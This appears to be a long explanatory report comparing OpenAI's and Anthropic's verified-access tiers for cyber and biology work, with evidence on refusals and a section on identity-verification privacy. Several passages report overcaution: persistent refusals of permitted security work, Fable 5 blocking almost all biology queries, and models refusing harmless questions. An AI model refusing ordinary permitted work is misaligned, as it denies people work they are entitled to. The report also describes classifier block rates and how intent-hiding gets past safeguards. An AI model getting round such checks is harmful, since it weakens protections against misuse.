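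That may have changed with the model OpenAI released on November 5 and announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026). OpenAI says the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites the trade publication CyberScoop.

### Anthropic's program, from one level to three

Anthropic began with two separate programs. One of them, Project Glasswing, started in April 2026 and gave a small group of organizations Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic hadn't released to the public. Nolan (2026) covered the launch in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. Anthropic wanted to give the makers of critical software time to find and fix flaws before attackers got a model that could find them too.

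Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) had a single level, and it relaxed safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for approved applicants. Cycode, a software-security company that joined, says Anthropic divided the activities it blocked into two groups. Those with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked for everyone. Approval could unblock those that also have clear defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability. In an email of September 2, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told a customer that it would stop blocking basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work by default. The approval applied to one account, so a team with several had to apply for each.

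The US government had a say in who could use Mythos before Anthropic created its present tiers. In June, Anthropic restored access for selected organizations after getting the government's permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). When the US restricted another Anthropic model, Fable 5, around 100 security researchers signed an open letter, according to The Next Web, arguing that the ban took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk.

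On October 6, Anthropic merged the two programs into one with three tiers, a change it announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Every tier includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Moving up a tier permits riskier work on the same models, whereas moving from Blue to Red at OpenAI also adds models. Penetration testing, which the single level had included in basic form, now requires Red Team Access.

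Specialized Access has the narrowest eligibility. Applicants must show that they have authority to test systems such as power grids or interbank payment networks, and they must describe what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an applicant, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access. Anthropic reviews applicants with a US government agency, but on its help page it doesn't name the agency or say whether the government can veto an applicant.

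Members of Project Glasswing moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Some of the organizations with the fewest restrictions therefore got their access through the earlier program rather than by meeting the new requirements.

The table compares the two companies' tiers as of late November 2026 for OpenAI and early December for Anthropic.

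| Tier | Main permitted work | Who may apply | What approval changes | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Sorting and confirming flaws, code review, malware analysis, incident response | Organizations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general-purpose models | None given |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security assessments and vulnerability research | Organizations | Fewer refusals on newer models as well, plus specialist cyber models | None given |
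| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, building attack detection, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Fewer blocks on defensive work | Two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, developing exploits and other attack tools | Organizations | Fewer blocks on offensive work as well | Two weeks, but longer when demand is high |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organizations, with US government involvement in the review | The fewest blocks | None |

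### What stays off limits

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. A team with Specialized Access may look for a way into a power grid's control system if the operator agrees, but it may not damage the equipment. Attackers can avoid the ban on stated malicious intent by hiding theirs. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic still blocks Red Team users in real time if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems.

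The CVP relaxes only Anthropic's cyber safeguards, so a verified penetration tester who asks about a dangerous pathogen gets the same treatment as any other user.

Approved users must still follow OpenAI's cyber abuse policy and may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. But verification covers the user, not each job, so it usually doesn't show whether they have that permission.

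Approved users therefore still have some requests refused. Some have a setup problem like the ones the bank's engineer might have, and some have asked for work that belongs to a higher tier. Others ask for something the model is trained to refuse, and approval for a lower tier doesn't change that training. Some refusals are mistakes, and Anthropic warns that approved users may be blocked from permitted work while it refines its safeguards. OpenAI says that a request may fail because it seems offensive or is too ambiguous to complete safely.

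### Why work for clients needs separate approval

Both companies limit ordinary approval to a customer's own security work. If an approved security firm let its clients type their own prompts, it would give access to people the developer hadn't vetted. OpenAI forbids approved customers from reselling access or building it into a product for others.

Anthropic treats independent bug bounty research as a customer's own work, even though the researcher is testing someone else's software. Work for clients needs a second application after the first approval, and each service or product needs its own. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, and a firm that serves clients without this approval can lose its access. The rules depend on how close the client gets to the model:

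- In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude and review the results, and the client receives only the finished work. Anthropic accepts applications for this.
- In a constrained product, clients use a defensive tool that runs on Claude, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications only at the Defense Access level and only with data retention.
- If clients can prompt the model themselves, the firm can't yet get approval.

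Red Team Access is partly for penetration testing firms, but these rules require them to get the second approval before using it for paying clients, who are most of their business.

Anthropic had explained its reasoning in August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It considers direct access the riskiest arrangement because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harm. The risk is much lower if users receive only a specific output, such as a patch. Anthropic's product Claude Security works this way. It scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, without letting the customer prompt the model.

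Limiting the output partly substitutes for vetting, because a defender can benefit from Mythos without qualifying for direct access. But a thief might still scan stolen code, although Anthropic intends the tool only for code the customer owns.

OpenAI excludes "externally offered security services" from ordinary Daybreak approval. Companies that want to serve customers can apply to its partner program, where OpenAI's engineers help them build and validate their products before launch, including with safeguards. OpenAI was still gathering interest and expanding the program gradually.

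### How well the boundaries hold

An access tier can fail by blocking work its rules permit or by allowing work they don't. There is some evidence about both failures, mostly from the companies.

Axios reported in August 2026 that many cyber defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Getting approved for access didn't always solve the problem. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered for authorized offensive work to customers who had passed stronger checks, completed only 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's advanced test. OpenAI acknowledged that security researchers had complained of persistent refusals. Its next version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed about 95%of the requests.

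Anthropic tested its tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. The model tried each challenge five times under each set of safeguards, for 50 trials per set. Help Net Security gives the results:

- Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt.
- With Defense Access, they blocked 46 trials at some point, and the model succeeded in the other four.
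- With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

The 68% success rate under Red Team Access is close to the 67.6% that ETV Bharat reports for the model with no safeguards, so the 16 failures were probably due to the limits of the model's skill. This is fairly good evidence that classifiers won't interrupt an approved red team during this kind of work, although ten challenges can't represent everything a red team does.

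The Defense Access result is harder to judge. Multistage attacks belong to a higher tier, so the safeguards appear to have been right to block 46 trials and wrong to let four succeed. If a dishonest Defense user had an independent 8% chance of success on each attempt, he would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. But the four successes may all have come from one easy challenge, in which case retrying the other nine might never work. Repeated blocks would also give Anthropic a reason to look at the account. However, some of the 46 blocked trials may have made useful progress first, because the safeguards stopped them "at some point" and not necessarily at the start.

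The CyScenarioBench results don't measure how often Defense Access interrupts ordinary permitted work, such as taking apart malware. A company could measure this by having defenders label a sample of blocked requests from approved accounts. The results also don't measure how reliably Red Team Access blocks what Anthropic still prohibits there, such as extortion. A company could test that by having testers with approved accounts attempt prohibited work.

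For simple tasks, approval may make no difference. *Daybreak Blue vs ChatGPT* (Blanco, 2026) describes a developer's experiment with ten security audits of anchor-cms, a program for managing websites. Blue and standard ChatGPT found the same serious bugs, and neither refused. Ten runs on one program are weak evidence, but the result agrees with both companies' advice that people can use the standard models to review code and write patches.

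Max Justicz, a Blue user and the technology chief of a robotics startup, told TechCrunch that OpenAI appeared to have made Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities (Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*). Nobody has confirmed this. Even if OpenAI hadn't changed the tier, a Blue user who switched from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would have noticed more refusals, because Blue on its own doesn't relax any restrictions on Astra.

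### What defenders have found and fixed

Anthropic makes the largest claim of benefit. It says Project Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and its own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total have been rated high or critical severity. According to ETV Bharat, the partner figure comes from only 33 reports, and the organizations sorted their findings differently. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because the survey reached only some partners. That estimate is an extrapolation and deserves less weight than the count.

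Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released so far, or about seven for every hundred vulnerabilities found. The two figures may not cover the same organizations, and patches take time, so the true rate could be higher. But if the gap is close to this wide, repair is now the bottleneck, and an AI system that finds flaws faster mostly adds to the backlog. Fernholz also notes that defenders can feel AI companies have given them more new work than they have the resources to do.

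The Glasswing figures are also weak evidence of how much approval helps a typical applicant. The partners were organizations responsible for critical software, and they used Mythos models before the three tiers existed. Measuring the benefit of approval would require comparing similar teams working on the same code with and without relaxed safeguards. The anchor-cms experiment made that comparison on a very small scale and found no benefit for the easiest kind of work. The benefit should be larger for tasks that the standard model refuses, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable, but the Glasswing count doesn't separate out those tasks.

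OpenAI reports that its own researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could combine them to corrupt memory and escape one of the browser's protective barriers. OpenAI says Google fixed the more serious flaw, now listed as CVE-2026-15903. A fix by the software's owner is better evidence than an AI company's own count of the flaws it has found, because the owner has to agree that the flaw is real. But since OpenAI's staff made this discovery, it demonstrates the model's ability without showing what program participants have done with it.

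OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and 948 in the Linux kernel. News reports disagree about what the Linux figure counts. Fernholz describes 948 "potential issues" for which OpenAI prepared patches. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, says that the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities and that the owners have patched everything OpenAI reported. The kernel's maintainers may not have accepted every patch OpenAI prepared, so the number fixed is uncertain. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or a little under $1,300 per issue.

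The technology chief of the security firm SpecterOps says that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI says the web-hosting company GoDaddy uses Blue to help developers review code and Red to test its products from an attacker's point of view. OpenAI published both accounts to promote the program, and neither includes a measured comparison with the standard models.

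The best evidence from outside the companies is a single case. Justicz, a security hobbyist, used GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue to search code in which he had found a bug years earlier. He asked for bugs as bad or worse. Two hours later, the model had found a severe vulnerability that could have let hackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He reported it to the Debian Project, which maintains the code and released a patch. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. He says he spent about $5,000 in total to find several exploits.

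Unlike most of the company figures, this case involves a named, ordinary Blue user who found a flaw and an independent maintainer who fixed it. Without a comparison run on the standard model, though, it's impossible to know whether Justicz needed Blue to find the flaw. He says he joined the program just by uploading a photo of his driver's license.

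## What approval unlocks for biology researchers

Individuals can apply to Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI's biology programs take applications only from companies, university laboratories and other research teams. These teams must describe their research as well as prove who they are. Anthropic's biology program also started with organizations.

### Why biology programs approve institutions

The harm that developers fear most in biology is an attack with a virus that spreads between people, which may be impossible to undo. By contrast, a software maker can patch a flaw after an attack, and a bank can restore its records from a backup. A developer therefore has good reason to turn away many honest biology applicants to avoid approving one attacker.

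That argument supports strict checks, but strict checks don't have to involve an institution. Governments clear individuals to handle secrets, and a developer could vet individual scientists just as closely. Work in other fields can also cause severe harm. Anthropic accepts only organizations for testing power grids but lets individuals apply for less dangerous cyber work, so developers may rely on institutions wherever the potential harm is severe.

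It's also uncertain how much AI models add to the danger. Marshall and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no statistically significant overall benefit in carrying out laboratory procedures relevant to virology, although novices with AI help showed signs of doing better on some steps. The trial could have missed a real effect, because many people in both groups failed to complete the whole procedure. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, based on the company's own assessments, that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else.

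Another reason to involve institutions is that a dangerous request in biology can look routine. Anthropic points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who wanted to use the pathogen or the toxin as a weapon could ask for the same help.

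But cyber requests are just as ambiguous, and both companies still let individuals apply for their lower cyber tiers. An institution can confirm details that a passport doesn't show, such as whether the user works on a vaccine and who supervises the project. This helps only if the institution is honest. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a grant application, linked to a military research institute, that presented its researchers as civilians.

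The best argument for approving institutions in particular is that many laboratories already have biosafety committees, which review risky experiments before they begin. A developer can rely on this oversight instead of building its own. However, these committees cover only part of the work. OpenAI recommends GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life scientists, mainly to bioinformaticians, computational biologists and early discovery biologists. They do much of their work on a computer, where a committee that reviews laboratory experiments may never see it. Another OpenAI program permits regulatory work and "life-sciences diligence", and an investment firm examining a biotech company may have no laboratory.

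Developers may also have a commercial reason, since most of OpenAI's biology access routes involve a business agreement and the organizations that sign one are valuable customers. The agreement gives OpenAI someone to hold responsible, but it is poor evidence of how a laboratory handles pathogens.

### OpenAI's routes for life scientists

OpenAI strengthened its biology safeguards in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published by OpenAI, describes ChatGPT agent as the first model the company treated as highly capable in biology. OpenAI has acknowledged that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. It now offers relaxed safeguards on its general-purpose models and, separately, access to GPT-Rosalind.

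OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page updated in June 2026, describes relaxed safeguards for selected institutions that already have a service agreement. An institution asks its OpenAI account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and planned work. By September, organizations could apply through a public form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Neither page mentions the other program, so it's unclear whether the form replaced the earlier route.

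GPT-Rosalind began in April 2026 as a preview for Enterprise customers in the United States. Early users included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organization could get access if it did legitimate research with a clear public benefit, had controls against misuse, and limited access to approved users in a secure environment. In September, OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide. By November, the program had two tiers, Discovery and Research (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*).

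The table shows the rules for each route, with the date of the page that gives them. The Biodefense page has no date.

| Route | Who applies | What approval changes | Monitoring | What approval doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Access Program (June 2026) | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use topics | OpenAI watches closely for abuse | Weaponization and "other acute risks" |
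| Trusted Access for Biology Research (September 2026) | Organizations whose mission fits the research | Approved biology work on general-purpose models | The customer names someone to oversee access | Work outside the approved application |
| Rosalind Discovery (November 2026) | Organizations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | A Rosalind 5.5 model with safeguards specific to this tier | Stricter than in Research | Research models, outside users |
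| Rosalind Research (November 2026) | The same organizations, after further review | GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Rosalind Research, with their own safeguards | Less strict than in Discovery | Outside users |
| Rosalind Academic Plan (November 2026) | Labs at US universities | GPT-Rosalind, with free seats | Not stated | API access, other labs at the university |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Teams building defenses against biological threats, in any country | Free access to GPT-Rosalind and help with launching a product | Not stated | Not stated |

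OpenAI's public form for general-purpose models doesn't specify which requests the models will stop refusing after approval. It permits uses including vaccine development, genomics and supervised teaching, but each customer may do only the work in its approved application. The form is more specific about the customer's duties, which include reporting suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund.

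GPT-Rosalind's Discovery tier is for everyday work, such as reviewing literature, analyzing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Organizations that want Research access for "frontier" work have to pass another review, and OpenAI then monitors them less strictly. This seems sensible if the review does identify trustworthy laboratories, but OpenAI doesn't describe what the review examines or how the monitoring differs.

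Approval for Research doesn't guarantee access to the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI offers to a limited set of approved organizations. In an Enterprise workspace, the model stays off for the first two weeks unless an administrator turns it on. Using any Rosalind model through the API requires separate approval.

How much a scientist gains from GPT-Rosalind depends on the task. In OpenAI's April tests, the model beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research work such as literature searches and protocol design.

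OpenAI also tested the model with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on unpublished RNA sequences. The model's best of ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does, and at about the 84th percentile at generating sequences. But a scientist working on a new problem may not know which of ten answers is best.

None of these tests measures refusals. OpenAI published completion rates for advanced requests under its cyber tiers, but its announcement and help pages for the biology programs give no equivalent, so an applicant can't tell how many of her blocked requests would go through with Discovery or Research access.

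**University labs.** The Academic Plan is for US university labs without an OpenAI Enterprise agreement. The scientist who runs the lab (the principal investigator) applies or names a lab lead to do it. Labs at universities with an Enterprise agreement request access through the university's administrator. One lab's approval doesn't cover another lab just because they share a university email domain. OpenAI warns that the data protections in its Enterprise contracts don't automatically apply to the Academic Plan. Its main Rosalind help page doesn't specify whether labs on the plan get Discovery or Research.

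**Biodefense developers.** Rosalind Biodefense supports teams working on problems such as detecting outbreaks early or screening DNA orders. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is building software that flags dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI separately extended access to selected US government and allied partners, and to CEPI, an international coalition that wants to shorten vaccine development to 100 days.

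OpenAI limits Discovery and Research approvals to an organization's internal work and forbids putting the model into products for outside users, yet it sponsors Biodefense developers to build tools that other people will use. A developer could meet both conditions by using GPT-Rosalind to design a screening tool that runs without it. OpenAI doesn't say whether it expects developers to do this.

### Anthropic's filters and the 85% figure

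By May 2025, Anthropic was exempting some manually vetted customers from its biology classifiers. Far more biologists encountered its safeguards in June 2026, when it released Fable 5. HLTH (2026) reported that the system passed certain sensitive queries to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers quickly objected to the rerouting.

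Anthropic has since said that it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected many mistakes but didn't want to hold the model back from everyone else for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

Anthropic calls the rerouting a fallback, and by August the fallback model was Opus 5. A fallback is milder than a refusal when the user still gets an answer from a capable model, but the second model may refuse too. Marshall and colleagues didn't test Opus 5, but they found that Opus 4.8, the original fallback, refused about 95% of their high-risk and dual-use biology prompts.

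On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the filter, a classifier that learns from written rules about which content is restricted and which is permitted. Anthropic calls these rules a constitution. It rewrote them to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The new version still blocks some requests that are almost certainly harmless as a safety margin, but fewer than the old version did.

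Anthropic says that the change reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published on September 1, applies that figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, although The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described it as an 85% cut in blocked questions. Someone who wants help understanding a blood test should notice a large improvement, but a virologist may notice none, because Anthropic still rerouted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. In August, Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

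The 85% is also a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how often the filter still makes mistakes. If the old filter stopped 40 of every 100 harmless questions, the new one stops 6, but if the old one stopped 10, the new one stops only one or two. Anthropic's two announcements don't give the old or new error rate, or the rate at which dangerous requests now get through, although Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still "generally" catches them.

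Students, patients and doctors got this improvement without verifying their identity. At least for elementary questions, then, the problem was partly a crude classifier, and a better one fixed much of it. Identity checks matter more for professional work, where a harmless request and a dangerous one can be worded identically.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Professionals can get access to Anthropic's restricted biology capabilities through the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), which Anthropic developed with the US government. In late August 2026, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants and offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. To qualify for a subscription, the head of a lab at an academic or nonprofit institution had to complete a verification form, but completing it didn't unlock restricted biology. Biologists and chemists with these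 subscriptions remained limited to Opus models for their research.

Anthropic published the name and outline of the program, the LSVP, on September 1. Participants use Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. The program adjusts the biology safeguards for professional research and development and leaves the others in place. At the time, only a set of US organizations had access to Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government to add more in the United States and abroad. Anthropic didn't publish the eligibility rules, the number of participants enrolled, or the government's role in choosing them.

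In a later summary, Anthropic describes the LSVP as open to life science professionals and says it covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with safeguards "more permissive for biology-related work". With Opus added, approval could also reduce refusals by the model that handles Fable's fallbacks. Participants must still follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on November 12 and includes prohibitions that apply to all users.

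The best available evidence of what participants gain comes from protein design. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and had it create binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. Creating binders is an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organizations tested the designs in the laboratory. Across 12 targets, nearly 50% of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic says is typical.

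On three of the targets, the designs bound ten times more strongly than the best entries in competitions run by the company Adaptyv Bio. For one of these, a protein from the Nipah virus, Anthropic compared its results only with designs aimed at the same site. An entrant who targeted a different part of the protein did about as well as Mythos.

Fable reroutes molecular design requests, so a scientist without approval has to use Opus 5 for this work. Anthropic doesn't report how Opus 5 did on the same targets, so it isn't clear how much that scientist loses.

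### Which biology content should need approval

OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to relax safeguards for research while continuing to block the most dangerous requests, but neither gives much detail about where the line falls. The three sets of prompts in BioTIER, the July 2026 test by Marshall and colleagues, draw the line more precisely:

- **Open to everyone:** ordinary biology, as well as general or widely known information about risky topics.
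- **Open to verified scientists:** dual-use methods, such as general techniques for engineering viruses, measuring how much pathogen a sample contains, and passaging (growing a pathogen through repeated rounds in cells or animals).
- **Closed even to verified scientists:** help with obtaining live high-risk pathogens, getting around the screening of DNA orders, or judging whether an engineered organism could cause a pandemic. Biosecurity specialists could get access after deeper vetting, to test what a model can still do once safeguards are in place.

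Marshall and colleagues also label each prompt in the restricted groups that involves a select agent, a pathogen or toxin under special government regulation. A developer could use such labels to match a laboratory's permissions to the agents it may legally handle, which would be much narrower than approving an organization for biology in general.

The researchers recommend this system of access but didn't test it. They tested how models treat an ordinary user. They sent each prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers, as a single message without tools, and recorded whether the model supplied what the prompt asked for. They didn't check whether the answers were correct or would work in a laboratory. No user in the study had a verified account, so the results don't show whether a model can help a scientist with dual-use methods and still refuse the most dangerous requests.

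Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the two restricted groups, while DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6%. But Sonnet also answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. Most of its mistakes were on harmless questions about risky subjects, which are probably the questions that people who work on vaccines or biosafety ask most often.

A model can refuse more restricted prompts without refusing many more harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, it refused 73.5% of restricted prompts, up from 45.5%, while its answers to harmless prompts had barely changed.

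The combined refusal score would be misleading for a trusted-access program. A model that followed the paper's recommendation for verified scientists would refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts and answer the 149 dual-use ones, so it would score 63%, well below GPT-5's 73%. To evaluate a program like Rosalind Research, a tester would have to run the prompts from an approved account and score the two groups separately.

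As in cyber work, requiring approval protects less when open-weight models answer the same requests without it. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, but the test can't show whether its answers were good enough to matter.

### A vaccine researcher's requests

Suppose that a virologist at an American company is developing a live vaccine, made from a weakened form of a mosquito-borne virus. She wants an AI model to do three things:

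1. Summarize the published trials of similar vaccines.
2. Work out why the vaccine strain is growing poorly in the laboratory's cell cultures.
3. Predict which changes in the virus would let it escape the vaccine's protection, so that the company can prepare for them.

Before a company's virologist can use GPT-Rosalind, someone authorized to represent the company has to apply, verify the organization and describe the research. A verified owner or administrator of the company's OpenAI account then accepts the terms and prices and authorizes activation. Finally, the company's administrators give the virologist permission to use the model, and she has to select it in the approved workspace.

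The published rules settle the easiest request but leave the others partly or wholly open:

| Request | Default access | Discovery | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize trials | Very likely answered | Answered, since literature review is a listed use | Answered |
| Explain poor growth | Unclear | Unclear. Interpreting protocols and planning experiments are listed uses, but the tier's safeguards may still block details about growing a virus | Probably answered, though no published rule guarantees it |
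| Predict escape from the vaccine | Probably refused, but unclear | Unclear | Unclear. The answer could improve the vaccine or help someone defeat it |

The default results are uncertain partly because a model's behavior can change after its release. Marshall and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of the restricted prompts in May 2026 and 52.3% in early July. If the virologist had asked about the poor growth both times, she might have been refused in May and answered in July without applying for access.

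If a university partner is running the cell cultures, its staff can't use her company's access even after the company is approved, because OpenAI restricts approval to internal work by authorized people. The university would need its own approval, perhaps through the Academic Plan.

On Fable 5.1, the questions about growth and escape would go to an Opus model because they involve virology research. As an LSVP participant, she could put them to Mythos 5.1 instead. The question about growth looks like the professional research the program is meant to support, but Anthropic didn't explain in its September description how the safeguards would treat the question about escape.

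A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing sample requests and showing how each tier handles them. OpenAI did this for its cyber program, using the example of the Mac program that decrypts a browser's cookies. Its help page for GPT-Rosalind has no such examples for Discovery and Research.

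## What applicants give up in privacy

A virologist or penetration tester who uses this kind of access gives up two sets of data. Her identity records include the image of her identity document, her selfie, a face template (measurements that software takes from a face to match it with another picture) and the result of the identity check. Her usage records contain her prompts, the model's outputs and any safety flags on them. Different companies may hold the two sets, but her account links them.

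Linking an applicant's identity to their usage log creates a risk that neither record poses alone. A thief can use a stolen passport image to impersonate its owner, or learn about an unpatched browser flaw from an anonymous log of questions about it. If the two are linked, the thief also learns who is working on the flaw, and so whose laptop to break into for the finished exploit. An investigator could also misread the log, because an approved user's ordinary work can look criminal out of context. Deleting the passport image later doesn't remove the link, since the account usually still has a name, an email address and payment details.

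### Identity records at Anthropic and OpenAI

Persona collects and holds the documents and selfies of Anthropic's applicants. Anthropic is the data controller, so it decides how Persona may use the data and how long Persona keeps it. Anthropic's staff can open a record through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but they don't copy the images to Anthropic's systems. A breach of Anthropic's servers therefore shouldn't expose any passports, although a stolen staff login to Persona's platform might.

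Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is, not to train its models. But its contract lets Persona use the data to get better at preventing fraud, so an applicant's passport could help Persona check the customers of other companies. Anthropic doesn't specify whether Persona may train software on the images, or whether it must later delete what it learned from them.

Anthropic's privacy policy has explicitly covered identity-verification records since July 8, 2026. According to ConductAtlas's comparison of the old and new wording, "Verification Data" includes the ID number and date of birth on the document, a photo or video of the person, and face templates. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the July changes to Free, Pro and Max accounts, so they cover an independent researcher who applies for Defense Access on a Pro plan. It's less clear which written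 terms protect an employee who photographs her passport for her company's Enterprise application.

The policy also lets Anthropic disclose data more freely than its help page on identity checks does. On the help page, Anthropic promises to share identity data outside Persona only when valid legal process requires it. Under the policy, it may give personal data to the authorities or other third parties without a court order if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with illegal activity or enforce its terms. A cautious applicant would assume the broader rule applies.

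Anthropic hasn't published a retention period. It says Persona deletes the data within limits that Anthropic sets, but according to The State of AI, a company spokesperson didn't say when, and the new policy gives no period for IDs, selfies, videos or face templates. Roblox, a gaming company that also uses Persona, says it has images deleted immediately after processing. Anthropic may need to keep them longer to hear an appeal or investigate misuse. That would justify a period of, say, months, but it wouldn't justify leaving the period unpublished.

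Face templates are the most sensitive of these records because nobody can change their face after a leak. PPC Land notes that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives biometric data stricter protection, and that an Illinois law also covers face templates.

OpenAI's users usually send Persona a short video of their face as well as a document and a selfie, according to DL News. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, a user pointed out that Persona's documentation describes how its customers can retrieve a government ID check through software. OpenAI could therefore probably look up an applicant's document, as Anthropic can, but the documentation doesn't show that it does.

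It is unclear how long OpenAI keeps applicants' data on file. The forum user wrote that Persona deletes face scans within three years and guessed that it keeps IDs indefinitely. *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, a security vendor's page, mentions a one-year limit in OpenAI's privacy policy and claims that Persona's code contradicts it by allowing three years. Both figures could be right, since Persona's software could allow three years while OpenAI, as its customer, chooses one. Neither source is from OpenAI, so an applicant for Daybreak may want to ask the company before uploading anything.

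### The exposed Persona code

The three-year figure became widely known in February 2026, when security researchers found part of Persona's code on the open internet. According to L33tz in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web*, the researchers had been looking for a way around the age check on Discord, a chat app that had been testing Persona. They found 2,456 files on a site that Persona was building for government customers. The files were source maps, which can be used to turn the compressed code that runs in a browser back into readable code.

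The code showed what Persona's software could do for its customers:

- run 269 different checks on a person
- compare a selfie with photographs of people on watchlists and of politically prominent people
- search for news reports linking the person to terrorism, espionage or other trouble
- send suspicious activity reports, which banks file about possible money laundering, to American and Canadian agencies
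- keep names, faces, ID numbers and device data for up to three years

The researchers then drew inferences that the code didn't prove. They concluded from a web address, openai-watchlistdb.withpersona.com, that OpenAI might have built a watchlist database covering all its users. They suggested that, at worst, the software could automatically report people to the government. They also noticed that part of the government site shared the name ONYX with a surveillance tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had bought. But they found no direct link to that tool and couldn't establish that data passed between the government site and the system OpenAI used.

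Persona denied that the exposure had affected any customer data. It said it had disabled the subdomain within an hour of learning about the researchers' post (Harris (2026), in *Post-incident review*). The company later told Malwarebytes that it had kept this test environment separate from its working systems, that no customer used all 269 checks, and that it worked with no federal agency (Malwarebytes (2026), in *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*). Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, argued that the files were a readable version of code already on every user's device (Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*).

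vmfunc, one of the researchers, published an email in which Song called the source maps an oversight and acknowledged that Persona hadn't started an in-depth security review of the project. Song also wrote that a couple of agencies were interested in using Persona to check the identities of remote federal employees. Persona could therefore truthfully say it had no federal customers while trying to win some.

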